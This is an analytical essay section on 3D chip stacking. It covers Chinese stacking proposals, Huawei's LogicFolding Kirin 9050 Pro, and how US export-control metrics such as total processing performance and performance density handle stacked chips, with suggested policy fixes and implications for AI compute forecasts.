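A company that can buy any process can choose between adding a second tier and moving to smaller transistors. Chinese designers mostly don't have that choice, because export controls keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest features, out of China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, therefore has to print fine features with older machines, using several exposures per layer.

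Two Chinese engineers have argued that stacking can make up for using an older process. Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in the China Semiconductor Industry Association, wants to bond DRAM to 14 nm logic. He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, wants to split the logic itself across several tiers, and Huawei already sells a phone chip based on her idea.

### Wei Shaojun's 14 nm processor

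In a November 2025 speech, Wei said that 14 nm logic bonded to 18 nm DRAM could perform comparably to NVIDIA's 4 nm chips, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*. He said a computing centre built this way, with 10²¹ operations per second, would use 85% less energy than "traditional architectures" and cost 57% as much. He did not name an NVIDIA chip as the baseline for those savings. TrendForce reports a milder claim, that the design could approach the performance of NVIDIA's chips.

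3DTested's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* gives the proposed processor's speed as 120 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA's 4 nm chips, such as the H100 and the GB200, are made on a variant of TSMC's 5 nm process and are far faster. If the 120 trillion is a 16-bit rate, the proposed processor is about an eighth as fast as the H100 and a twentieth as fast as the GB200.

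The figure itself is believable, because NVIDIA once sold something very similar. Its V100 of 2017 used a 12 nm process, an improved version of TSMC's 16 nm, and did 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second on an 815-square-millimetre die at 300 watts. It is a reasonable stand-in for what 14 nm logic can do:

- **Energy:** the V100 uses 2.4 picojoules per operation at its peak (300 W ÷ 125 trillion), and the H100 uses 0.71, so the older chip needs 3.4 times as much. TSMC's stated power savings from 16 nm to 7 nm (55%) and from 7 nm to 5 nm (30%) multiply to nearly the same factor, 3.2.
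- **Area:** matching one H100 takes about eight V100-sized dies. A designer who got as much work from each transistor as NVIDIA does in the H100 would still need nearly four, because the older process fits only about 26 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 98 million.
- **Bandwidth:** this is where the proposal gains. Li and colleagues' test chip with bonded DRAM has twice the GB200's bandwidth.

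### Training on old silicon

Training gains little from extra bandwidth, so the next table compares only arithmetic. It shows what a centre of the size Wei described would need at peak 16-bit rates. The 14 nm row uses 120 trillion operations per stack and the V100's energy per operation. The 7 nm row uses the A100's figures, since SMIC can also make chips of that class.

| Processor | Processors needed | Large logic dies | Power |
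|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm stack | 8.3 million | 8.3 million | 2.4 GW |
| 7 nm stack | 3.2 million | 3.2 million | 1.3 GW |
| H100 | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | 0.7 GW |
| GB200 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 0.5 GW |
| Rubin | 250,000 | 500,000 | 0.45 GW |

The 14 nm centre would draw five times as much power as one with GB200s and use ten times as many logic dies. At 64 dies per wafer, the logic would take 130,000 wafers before any losses to defects, and each layer of DRAM would take about as many again. A country with plenty of electricity might accept the power use, but it would also have to connect 8.3 million processors, and training slows when processors wait for one another.

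Better memory can't close this gap. At 3.85 picojoules per bit, the V100's memory uses about 28 of the GPU's 300 watts at full speed, so even memory that needed no energy would save only about a tenth of the power. For Wei's 85% saving to hold against the GB200 in training, the stack would have to use 0.07 picojoules per operation, about 1/33 of what the V100 needs. His cost figure also looks doubtful. Matching one GB200 takes 21 stacks, so for that figure to hold, each stack would have to cost less than 3% of a GB200.

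### Decoding on old silicon

The proposal compares much better on decoding. The next table covers the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, stored at 8 bits. It assumes that the 14 nm stack has the same 16 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 80 gigabytes of memory as Li and colleagues' design, and that 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones and use half the energy. Reading a bit takes 0.77 picojoules in the stack and 3.85 in the GB200. The table leaves out the KV cache, leakage and communication.

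| | 14 nm stack | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| One user: tokens per second | 229 | 114 |
| One user: energy per token | 0.60 J | 2.19 J |
| 64 users: tokens per second | 1,700 | 7,300 |
| 64 users: energy per token | 0.17 J | 0.07 J |

For a single user, the stack on the older process is twice as fast as the newer chip and uses 73% less energy, close to Wei's 85%. His claim makes most sense if it refers to single-user work.

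The advantage disappears as the batch grows. The stack reaches its arithmetic limit at about eight users, while the GB200 keeps getting faster up to about 313. The GB200 becomes more energy-efficient than the stack at around 13 users and faster at around 15. With 64 users, matching one GB200 takes four or five stacks, which use 2.6 times the energy per token. That is far fewer stacks than the 21 needed in training, and a company that can't buy GB200s might find the disadvantage tolerable.

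Heat should be less of a problem than it is for a GPU with memory on top, because logic made on an older process spreads its heat over a larger area, which is better for the DRAM. Together, the logic and DRAM would draw about 400 watts, or just under 50 watts per square centimetre, well below the 80 or so at which Mo and colleagues found workable designs.

These figures are calculations for a design that Tom's Hardware calls hypothetical, having found no evidence that the chip exists. The Alibaba chip shows that bonding DRAM to logic made on an older process works. But nobody has shown a full-size processor with several DRAM layers, built entirely in China, or the software to run large models on it.

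### Huawei's tau scaling

Huawei starts from a better process and makes a different argument. He Tingbo (2026), in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, proposes that chipmakers should stop measuring progress by transistor size and measure it by delay, which engineers write as τ (tau). Smaller transistors were useful, she argues, because they switched faster and sat closer together. Anything else that shortens the delay should count equally, whether it is in a transistor, a circuit, a chip or a whole data centre. Her rule for each generation is:

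new delay = old delay ÷ α

She puts α at about 1.3 per year for phones and up to 10 for AI systems. This rule is a target, with α being whatever engineers manage to achieve, and unlike Dennard's rule it does not follow from any physical relationship.

Huawei's LogicFolding technique shortens the wires on a processor's critical path, the slowest chain of logic gates and wires that a signal has to cross within one clock cycle. The processor's clock speed depends on this path. LogicFolding divides the path's gates between two tiers and joins them with very fine hybrid bonds. The bonds have to be nearly as close together as the chip's upper wiring, or signals would have to detour to reach them. He Tingbo recommends a bond pitch less than three times the pitch of the top wiring. Huawei's first LogicFolding chip has bonds 1.5 micrometres apart over wires 0.72 micrometres apart, a ratio of about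 two.

That pitch is a real achievement, because TSMC's production pitch is 6 micrometres, which gives Huawei 16 times as many positions for connections per square millimetre. Over a die of 121 square millimetres, a 1.5-micrometre grid has about 54 million positions, which is consistent with the 50 million vertical connections Huawei reports. According to Caixin Global (2026), only 5 to 10 million of those connections carry signals, and the rest help distribute power.

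Huawei gets this pitch by bonding whole wafers. In TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, B.W. Yang of National Tsing Hua University explains that export controls are stricter on machines that bond single dies than on those that bond wafers. Yang adds that Chinese toolmakers now supply bonding equipment too.

### Where the power saving comes from

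Huawei calls the chip Kirin 2026 in its papers and sells it as the Kirin 9050 Pro. In May, He Tingbo reported that its fastest processor core runs at 3.1 gigahertz, up from 2.75 in the flat Kirin 9030 Pro, and is 41% more power-efficient. An updated paper in July added production data, and a third paper in September addressed the objection that a folded chip would overheat. TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026) gives the September paper's main results: at equal performance, the core uses 41% less power, the graphics processor 58% less, and the neural processing unit (NPU, a small AI accelerator inside the phone chip) 66% less.

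(The two 41% figures don't mean the same thing. A core that is 41% more efficient uses 29% less power. The September figure fits the other data better.)

Huawei also disclosed the voltages, so the causes of the savings can be separated. Dividing out the square of the voltage leaves the contribution of shorter wires and other design changes. The calculation ignores leakage.

| | Voltage | Saving from voltage alone | Reported saving | Left for wires and design |
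|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor core | 1.1 to 0.9 V | 33% | 41% | 12% |
| NPU | 0.85 to 0.55 V | 58% | 66% | 19% |

The remaining 12 and 19% are about what shorter wires should save. Huawei says that moving data takes more than 80% of the energy in its chips and that folding shortens typical wires by 20%, which would save 16% of the total energy.

Folding also accounts for part of the processor core's lower voltage. Signals arrive sooner, and the designer can use the spare time to run the transistors more slowly at a lower voltage. According to TechSoda, the core also takes up only 62.5% of its old footprint. If so, its power density fell by about 6% despite the second tier, which is good evidence against the claim that a folded chip must run hotter.

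The NPU result is less impressive than it looks, because a flat chip with more silicon could save energy in the same way. The NPU's clock is 63% slower, but it still does 29 trillion operations per second, so it must do about 2.7 times as much work per cycle and presumably has far more arithmetic units. Its power density fell more than its power did, which implies that its footprint grew by about a quarter, in addition to any area a second tier provides.

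Taken at face value, a 41% power saving is worth more than one of TSMC's recent steps (25 to 30%) but less than two, and Huawei needs several. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart the Kirin 9030 for SemiAnalysis in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* and found that SMIC's best process, N+3, is about as dense as TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. They also found that Huawei's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core draws 1 watt and is 20% faster. Cutting the Huawei core's power by 41% would bring it to about 2.7 watts, and Apple's core would still do 3.2 times as much work per watt. Some of that gap comes from the design of the cores, and a small core is usually more efficient than a fast one, but folding hasn't closed the gap.

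### What the teardowns found

Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro in September 2026, and two outside groups had published its internal structure by early October. The chip-analysis firm Kurnal Insights photographed its two dies. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports that each die measures 120.65 square millimetres. One holds the computing logic, and the other holds SRAM and cache.

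The technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut open Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that SMIC makes the upper die on its N+3 process and the lower one on its older N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. About 80,000 through-silicon vias (TSVs) carry power and signals up through the lower die and take up 8% of its usable area.

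Huawei's chip apparently stacks little logic on other logic. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) describes the lower die as mostly cache and input-output circuits, which makes the chip similar to AMD's 3D V-Cache. Huawei divides its chip more finely, however. Bùi writes that every major block spans both dies, with a core's execution units on top and its first- and second-level caches directly underneath. AMD's extra die only adds more of the cache farthest from the core. He Tingbo had called the first version "deliberately conservative", with folding only along selected critical paths.

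The teardowns confirm the structure. The power savings are Huawei's own measurements.

### Counting transistors by footprint

Huawei's boldest promise is that its chips will reach a transistor density equivalent to that of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Whether they do will depend on how one counts density.

He Tingbo reports a rise from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre for the Kirin 9050 Pro. Her formula divides two transistors by the area of the smallest cell that holds them. It gives 154 million for the Kirin 9030, based on the dimensions of 57 by 228 nanometres that Ahmad and Wagner measured on that chip. The usual industry formula gives 113 million for the same chip.

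The figure of 238 million transistors per square millimetre also counts both tiers. Each layer averages 119 million, which is lower than before. The chip uses about 241 square millimetres of silicon, roughly 1.7 times as much as the Kirin 9030 that Ahmad and Wagner measured. Folding gave Huawei more transistors in a phone-sized space, which is valuable in a phone, but SMIC still had to make the extra silicon.

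Ahmad and Wagner convert Huawei's 2031 target to 295 million by the usual formula and think reaching it requires a third tier, some EUV, or a large further shrink with the older machines. They also apply Huawei's way of counting to AMD's MI450X, which stacks a 2 nm die on a 3 nm one. That gives 460 million in 2026, so stacking can't close a density gap if the companies ahead stack too.

### Believers and doubters

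Some analysts think the industry has been too dismissive. IT之家 reports that the research firm Bernstein calls the Kirin 9050 Pro an underrated breakthrough and estimates that it cuts Huawei's lag behind Apple from about four years to three. Yang thinks advanced packaging could become a viable alternative if Huawei extends folding beyond two tiers. Downing cites a Bloomberg report that Qualcomm will license the LogicFolding patents. Qualcomm has full access to TSMC, which suggests the ideas are valuable even to a company that doesn't need them to get around export controls.

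Sceptics mostly say Huawei has renamed something familiar. G. Dan Hutcheson of the teardown firm TechInsights writes in *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* (2026) that "there's little new here". According to a report on SemiWiki, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Huawei's approach a breakthrough for the company but no threat to TSMC, which has worked on die stacking for nearly a decade. Huang has an obvious interest in that view, and it is right about stacking in general, but TSMC has nothing in production with bonds as fine as Huawei's.

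Yield is the more serious doubt, because Huawei bonds whole wafers, including their faulty dies. He Tingbo puts the yield at nearly 100% "with smart redundancy", but that figure probably covers only the bonding. Caixin Global also quotes her as saying the chip's yield is slightly better than its predecessor's. IT之家 suspects that overall yield is still low, because Huawei uses the chip only in its most expensive phones. SemiAnalysis describes yields on SMIC's 7 nm-class processes as poor.

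Phone chips are easier to stack than larger chips because a small die is less likely to contain a defect. Suppose, for illustration, that SMIC's wafers have 0.3 defects per square centimetre. About 70% of 121-square-millimetre dies would then work, and if dies were stacked in pairs without testing them first, both would work in 48% of pairs. For 800-square-millimetre dies, that share would fall below 1%. Spare circuits would make many of the faulty pairs usable, but Huawei would still need wafers with far fewer defects or much smaller dies.

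Huawei's own schedule reflects this. Its Ascend AI accelerators will use side-by-side dies and more ordinary stacking until around 2030.

| Chip or target | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kirin 9050 Pro: two tiers, 1.5 µm pitch, 3.1 GHz | On sale, with two independent teardowns |
| Kirin for 2027: 1 µm pitch, 3.39 GHz | Test silicon |
| Kirin for 2028 and 2029: 3.71 and 4.0 GHz | In design |
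| Ascend 990, the first AI accelerator with LogicFolding | Planned for around 2030 |
| Density equivalent to 1.4 nm | Target for 2031 |
| Wei's 14 nm logic with 18 nm DRAM | Proposal |

The Ascend 990 may gain less from folding than the phone chip did. Much of a general-purpose core consists of long, irregular wires, while an accelerator repeats small arithmetic blocks that pass numbers to their neighbours, so it has fewer long wires for folding to shorten. Energy also matters more than delay in data centres. He Tingbo concedes this, calling tau "a time law, not a joule law". A system that runs ten times as fast on ten times the power would satisfy her rule but overload the grid.

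## How do stacked chips score on export-control measures based on die area?

Huawei and other Chinese companies stack chips partly because US export controls keep them from buying better ones. The same controls apply to stacked chips that American companies may want to sell abroad. Whether a chip needs a licence can depend on its speed divided by its die area, and a stacked chip's total die area is larger than its footprint.

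### The October 2023 formulas

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, first restricted AI chips in October 2022. A year later, BIS (2023) replaced the original limits with two measures. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (D = A × B + C), in trillions per second. Each step counts as two operations, as it does on most datasheets, so TPP is usually the advertised speed times the number of bits. A chip scores 4,800 if it does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. Sellers add up the rates of all the processing units on the chip, use the number format that gives the highest score, and leave out any gain from skipping zeros.

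The second measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The applicable die area, in square millimetres, includes every logic die made on a process with non-planar transistors. These transistors have a gate that wraps around a raised strip of silicon, unlike planar transistors, which are flat. The most common type is the FinFET, which most leading manufacturers adopted at around the 16 and 14 nm generation. The area therefore includes nearly all modern logic but excludes DRAM and older logic, such as 28 nm dies.

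The US control list covers AI chips in entry 3A090. Paragraph a covers the most powerful data-centre chips, and paragraph b covers weaker ones that a well-funded buyer could still use to train large models.

| TPP | In 3A090.a if density is | In 3A090.b if density is | Outside both if density is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any value | – | – |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 1.6 to 5.92 | Below 1.6 |
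| 1,600 to 2,400 | 5.92 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Below 3.2 |
| Below 1,600 | – | – | Any value |

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are also exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres.

BIS added performance density to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" and combining them. NVIDIA's A100, for example, has a TPP of 4,992 on 826 square millimetres, a density of 6.0. If NVIDIA cut the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and the same density, so it would still fall under 3A090.a. Four equal chips would fall outside the rule because each would have a TPP of 1,248, but a buyer would then have to connect four times as many chips.

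Density no longer affects whether export controls cover the leading accelerators, stacked or flat. Rubin's TPP is 140,000, 29 times the threshold at which 3A090.a applies regardless of die area. The density limits affect only chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800, and companies design many of these specifically to fit the rules.

### The rules in December 2026

The 2023 thresholds in the table still apply. BIS reprinted them unchanged in January 2025, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the latest rule, lists no changes to them. BIS has, however, changed how it decides on licences and which buyers need them.

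Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed some chip exports to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming denial. To qualify under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS names NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Total DRAM bandwidth covers memory both inside and outside the processor's package, so the bandwidth of DRAM bonded to the processor counts in full.

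Among other conditions, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment, and exports to China can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The rule's summary also limits the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. That would exclude any new stacked design, but the detailed conditions don't repeat the requirement.

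US tariff law uses the same two numbers. According to a copy of the tariff text from the trade firm Gomsa (2026), it covers chips in two narrow ranges:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with DRAM bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with DRAM bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

The H200 fits the first range, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. The second presumably describes the MI325X.

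In November 2026, BIS extended the controls to remote use. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply controlled chips to a data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, at one data centre or across several linked ones. The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that need a licence, with an exemption for American companies operating there.

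### One chip in six arrangements

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,000 on a single 800-square-millimetre FinFET die has a density of 5.0, which puts it in 3A090.b. The table shows how the score changes if the designer rearranges or adds silicon without making the chip faster.

| Arrangement | Applicable area (mm²) | Performance density | TPP per mm² of footprint | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
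| One flat 800 mm² FinFET die | 800 | 5.0 | 5.0 | b |
| Two bonded 400 mm² FinFET tiers | 800 | 5.0 | 10.0 | b |
| 200 mm² of circuits moved to a planar die underneath | 600 | 6.7 | 6.7 | a |
| Two transistor layers built on one 400 mm² die | 400, if the die counts once | 10.0 | 10.0 | a |
| The flat die plus an 800 mm² FinFET cache die | 1,600, if the cache die counts as logic | 2.5 | 5.0 | b |
| The flat die plus bonded DRAM | 800 | 5.0 | 5.0 | b |

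Folding the chip into two bonded tiers doubles its performance per footprint but leaves the official score unchanged, because the area of both dies counts. This seems reasonable, since the buyer gets the same computing power from the same amount of silicon, with at most a modest energy saving from shorter wires.

Moving circuits to an older process can raise a chip's performance density without making it compute faster. A designer may put input-output circuits on a cheap planar die below the processor. If that removes 200 square millimetres from the FinFET die, the density rises to 6.7, which is above the 5.92 threshold for 3A090.a. The designer could move at most 124 square millimetres before reaching that threshold.

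The 2023 definition is unclear about how to count the area of a monolithic 3D chip, which has two layers of transistors built on one wafer but is physically a single die. If the area counts once, the chip's score is twice that of two bonded dies with the same circuits. The definition is also ambiguous when whole wafers are bonded, because the manufacturer cuts the two dies out together as one piece. BIS presumably means to count the area of both dies, since each wafer goes through its own manufacturing process.

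A designer can also lower a chip's performance density by adding silicon. The definition covers "logic dies" and does not mention dies that hold only SRAM. If a FinFET cache die counts, adding one as large as the processor halves the density. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 would need more than 2,500 square millimetres in total, or about three dies at the reticle limit, to fall outside 3A090 altogether. Stacking makes this more practical because the extra dies can go under the processor instead of widening the package.

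### Low scores and fast memory

TPP measures peak arithmetic performance, so bonding DRAM to a chip does not raise its score. A chip designed for decoding may score lower than an ordinary accelerator because it has fewer arithmetic units.

In simulation, the design by Li and colleagues decodes 2.53 times as fast as an H200, but its TPP is only about 4,000. If its logic die is about 800 square millimetres, like the DRAM dies on the related test chip, its performance density is about 5, almost the same as that of the flat chip in the example above.

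The next table compares this design with real accelerators and with a hypothetical chip that has the same stacked memory but even less arithmetic. The densities of the GB200 and Rubin are minimums, because they assume the largest possible dies.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,000 | 3A090.a, case by case |
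| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 3A090.a, case by case |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 23 | 8,000 | 3A090.a, presumption of denial |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 82 | 19,200 | 3A090.a, presumption of denial |
| Li and colleagues' design | about 4,000 | about 5 | 16,000 | 3A090.b, presumption of denial |
| Hypothetical decoding chip, 800 mm² | 2,300 | 2.9 | 16,000 | Outside 3A090.a and b |

The January 2026 policy deals with Li and colleagues' design, because its bandwidth is about two and a half times the limit for case-by-case review. But that limit applies only when a seller needs a licence. The hypothetical chip in the last row is outside both paragraphs, so its bandwidth never comes into the decision. (The 14 nm design that Wei Shaojun proposed would be outside them too, with a TPP of about 1,920.)

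A chip like this could be very useful. If we ignore the KV cache, it would run the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples twice as fast as a GB200 for a single user, as Wei's stack would, and the GB200 would overtake it only at about 18 users.

NVIDIA's H20, made for the Chinese market, used the same gap without stacking memory on the processor. Its TPP of about 2,370 and density of 2.9 are just inside the limits for an uncontrolled chip, but its memory bandwidth is 4.0 terabytes per second, more than the H100's. In April 2025, NVIDIA disclosed that the US government had told it to obtain a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. The government therefore had to go beyond its published thresholds to control a flat chip. Bonded DRAM could offer several times the H20's bandwidth at the same score.

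The limit on performance density may also encourage this kind of design. At Rubin's density of 82, a chip with a TPP of 2,300 needs only 28 square millimetres of silicon, but it must have at least 719 square millimetres to stay below the limit of 3.2. The designer could fill the other 690 or so with SRAM, which would hold about 3 gigabytes on a recent process. That much SRAM is wasteful for training but helpful for decoding.

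The threshold for remote use has a similar weakness. A combined TPP of 12 million corresponds to 758 H200s or about 3,000 of Li and colleagues' stacked chips. If the simulated speed-up held at that scale, the stacked chips would decode as fast as about 7,600 H200s, so a data centre using them could provide about ten times as much decoding as one using H200s before reaching the threshold.

None of these thresholds accounts for energy use, so two chips with the same TPP and area get the same score even if one uses half the power. BIS asks for each chip's peak power in licence applications under the January 2026 policy, but sets no limit on it.

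Logic made entirely on planar processes is a smaller gap in the controls. Such a chip has an applicable die area of zero, so its performance density is undefined and, in practice, only the TPP limit of 4,800 applies to it. But planar processes are old, and Apple's 28 nm phone processor had about a tenth of the H100's transistor density. At that density, a full-size die would have a TPP of roughly 800 to 1,700, depending on whether each transistor contributed as much TPP as one in the V100 or the H100. Stacking several such dies could raise the total well above 1,600, but the result would use far more power than a modern chip.

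### Controls on the memory itself

BIS added separate limits for high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The measure is memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth ÷ area of the package or stack

Paragraph c of 3A090 covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM4 stack with 2,000 gigabytes per second would need an area of at least 1,000 square millimetres to fall outside the control, which is larger than the reticle limit. The definition covers any DRAM above the threshold, even if it doesn't follow the industry standard for HBM, so it includes custom DRAM made for bonding to a processor. Even the old DRAM in the Alibaba chip is above the threshold, at 2.3, and the SAIMEMORY module scores about 31.

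As reprinted in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), paragraph c covers HBM that is permanently attached to a control and interface die, as every ordinary HBM stack is. It excludes packages that combine HBM and logic if their dominant function is processing.

Stacked memory can need a licence when a company sells it separately but not when it is bonded to a processor that scores low enough. In principle, a buyer could order the memory attached to such a processor and then remove it. That might work with soldered HBM, but hybrid-bonded dies would be extremely difficult to separate without destroying them.

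The exclusion will also become harder to apply as memory makers put computing circuits in the base die, which Samsung plans to do. With enough of these circuits, a memory stack becomes a small processor with a lot of memory, and BIS's definition includes no test for deciding which function is dominant.

BIS also restricts what suppliers can sell to Chinese factories that make advanced DRAM, which it defines partly as DRAM with more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. BIS measures a stack's area by its footprint rather than by the total area of its dies. One layer of the Alibaba chip's DRAM stores 0.064 gigabits per square millimetre, but four layers would store about 0.26 and exceed the limit. Stacking can therefore make old DRAM count as advanced, whereas bonding two logic tiers does not change their performance density.

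A DRAM die also counts as advanced if it has more than 3,000 TSVs. This count excludes hybrid bonds, so a single DRAM die bonded face to face with a processor might have tens of thousands of data connections but few TSVs.

BIS also controls some of the machines used for stacking, including equipment that can etch TSVs at least ten times as deep as they are wide and that also meets limits on speed and evenness. Imec's reference via is exactly ten times as deep as it is wide.

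### Counting transistors in the package

Sellers can work out a chip's TPP from its design, but the factory that makes the chip may not be able to. In the January 2025 rule, BIS explains that customers can misstate a chip's performance, contracts may prevent the manufacturer from examining the design, and even the design file may not make the performance clear. A customer can also order dies that look harmless and have another company combine them in one package. BIS therefore chose to use the process node and the number of transistors, which manufacturers can check more easily.

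When a manufacturer or packaging company exports logic made on a 16 or 14 nm process or better, or with non-planar transistors, BIS presumes that the chip belongs in 3A090.a. One way to overcome this presumption is to show that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS calls the number the **aggregated approximated transistor count**:

count = sum over all advanced logic dies of (transistor density of the process × die area)

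The process density is the maximum number of transistors that can fit into a square millimetre, so the estimate may be well above the true transistor count. A company with a borderline chip can use design software to make a better estimate. Either the manufacturer must package the chip outside China and other restricted countries, or a packaging company on BIS's approved list must vouch for the count.

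The count includes the transistors in every advanced logic tier, so dividing them among stacked dies does not lower it. A full-size die as dense as the V100 has about 21 billion transistors, which is below the limit, but two of them bonded together have about 42 billion, which is above it. On TSMC's N2 process, only about 96 to 127 square millimetres of logic is enough to reach the limit, depending on the density estimate.

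For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS gives no figure for 2028 but presumably means the 2027 limit to continue. Its definition of HBM includes fast DRAM of any design, so the limit for a processor with bonded DRAM would probably stay at 30 billion.

Designers that BIS has approved can avoid the count, because their datasheet is enough to overcome the presumption. The initial list of approved designers had 33 names, including NVIDIA, AMD and Apple. The November 2026 rule gives designers in countries that need a licence for advanced chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

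### What could replace performance density

A simple change would be to require a licence for any data-centre chip above a certain DRAM bandwidth, whatever its TPP. BIS already has a suitable definition of DRAM bandwidth and uses it to decide on licences. In *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues for measuring bandwidth because faster memory helps companies train larger models, keep their chips busy, and use designs such as mixtures of experts. A limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second would cover the hypothetical decoding chip but not the H20.

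A limit on total DRAM bandwidth would not cover SRAM, so a designer could still sell a chip with several gigabytes of very fast stacked cache. Peak bandwidth can also be misleading, because programs may not be able to use all of a very deep stack's bandwidth, and a chip with little memory may need many other chips to run a large model. BIS could add limits on memory capacity and on the links between chips, both of which sellers already have to report, but designers could try to work around those limits too.

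**A score based on actual work** would combine arithmetic and bandwidth. Using the roofline model, BIS could estimate how many tokens per second a chip would produce with a standard language model. The result depends heavily on the number of users, however. For a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, counting only the parameters:

| Users | H200 (tokens/s) | Li and colleagues' design (tokens/s) |
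|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 229 |
| 16 | 1,100 | 3,500 |
| 256 | 14,100 | 3,500 |

The stacked design is over three times as fast with 16 users and a quarter as fast with 256, so BIS would have to choose a batch size or score each chip on several. It would also have to update the standard model as AI changes. Real benchmarks would capture more of what affects performance, but their results also depend on software, which companies can improve after the chip is exported.

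Critics found the original 2022 controls hard to apply. One told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule, and others complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". BIS considered publishing a guide to the calculation but decided to simplify the calculation instead. A score based on simulated workloads would undo some of that simplification.

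BIS could also divide TPP by footprint instead of die area. This would settle how to treat monolithic 3D, but it would give a folded chip twice the score of a flat one. Folding adds little to what a data centre can do, because package space is rarely what limits it, so the present rule handles folded chips better.

Counting planar dies in the area would stop a chip's score from rising when its designer moves input-output circuits to an older process, but it would also make the score cheaper to manipulate. The chip with 600 square millimetres of FinFET logic could get back below 5.92 by adding 76 square millimetres of planar silicon, which would cost about $5 at Bajarin's 28 nm price. The present rule also does little to discourage adding silicon just to lower the score, because the same area of FinFET silicon would cost only about $19 at his 3 nm price.

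The transistor count can't be diluted in this way, because extra silicon only increases it. But it doesn't measure what the transistors do. Apple's A18 Pro phone processor already has 20 billion transistors, and the counts of ordinary processors will keep rising. The count is therefore useful for deciding which orders deserve a closer look, as BIS uses it now, but less useful for deciding which chips need a licence.

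A limit on **performance per watt** would account for better transistors and some of the benefit of shorter wires. Sellers could weaken it by setting a higher power limit, which lowers a chip's rated efficiency, and buyers could then turn the power down.

Of these changes, a separate bandwidth limit for data-centre processors seems the most useful, because it closes the largest gap that stacking creates and relies on a number that laboratories already have to check. Manufacturers would still need the transistor count, since they can't easily verify bandwidth from a die that has no memory attached yet. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the 12-million threshold and the way BIS adds up linked data centres.

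## What should forecasts of AI compute assume about stacking?

Most forecasts of AI compute count operations per second, as the US export rules do, so they miss gains in memory bandwidth. Forecasters also usually extend a growth rate, which fits stacking poorly because each added tier gives a one-off increase in the work a chip can do, and growth then stops until the next tier arrives.

### One-off gains and growth rates

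A one-off gain can be spread over a period to compare it with a trend:

yearly growth = (tiers at the end ÷ tiers at the start)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

| Change over ten years | Total gain | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| One tier to two | 2× | 7% |
| One tier to four | 4× | 15% |
| One more tier every two years | 6× | 20% |
| Density doubling every two years | 32× | 41% |

Matching the last row with tiers alone would take 32 tiers after ten years, and manufacturers would have to add 16 of them in the final two years. If they add tiers at a steady pace, growth slows over time. In the third row, it falls from 41% a year at the start to 10% at the end.

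These figures are based on every tier running at full speed. With present cooling, two tiers do about 1.7 to 1.8 times the work of one, a gain of only 5 to 6% a year when spread over a decade.

Thinking of a one-off gain as a shift in time may be more useful. The computing power sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 1.7-fold gain in every chip brings any given total forward by seven months. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the same gain would bring it forward by 16 months.

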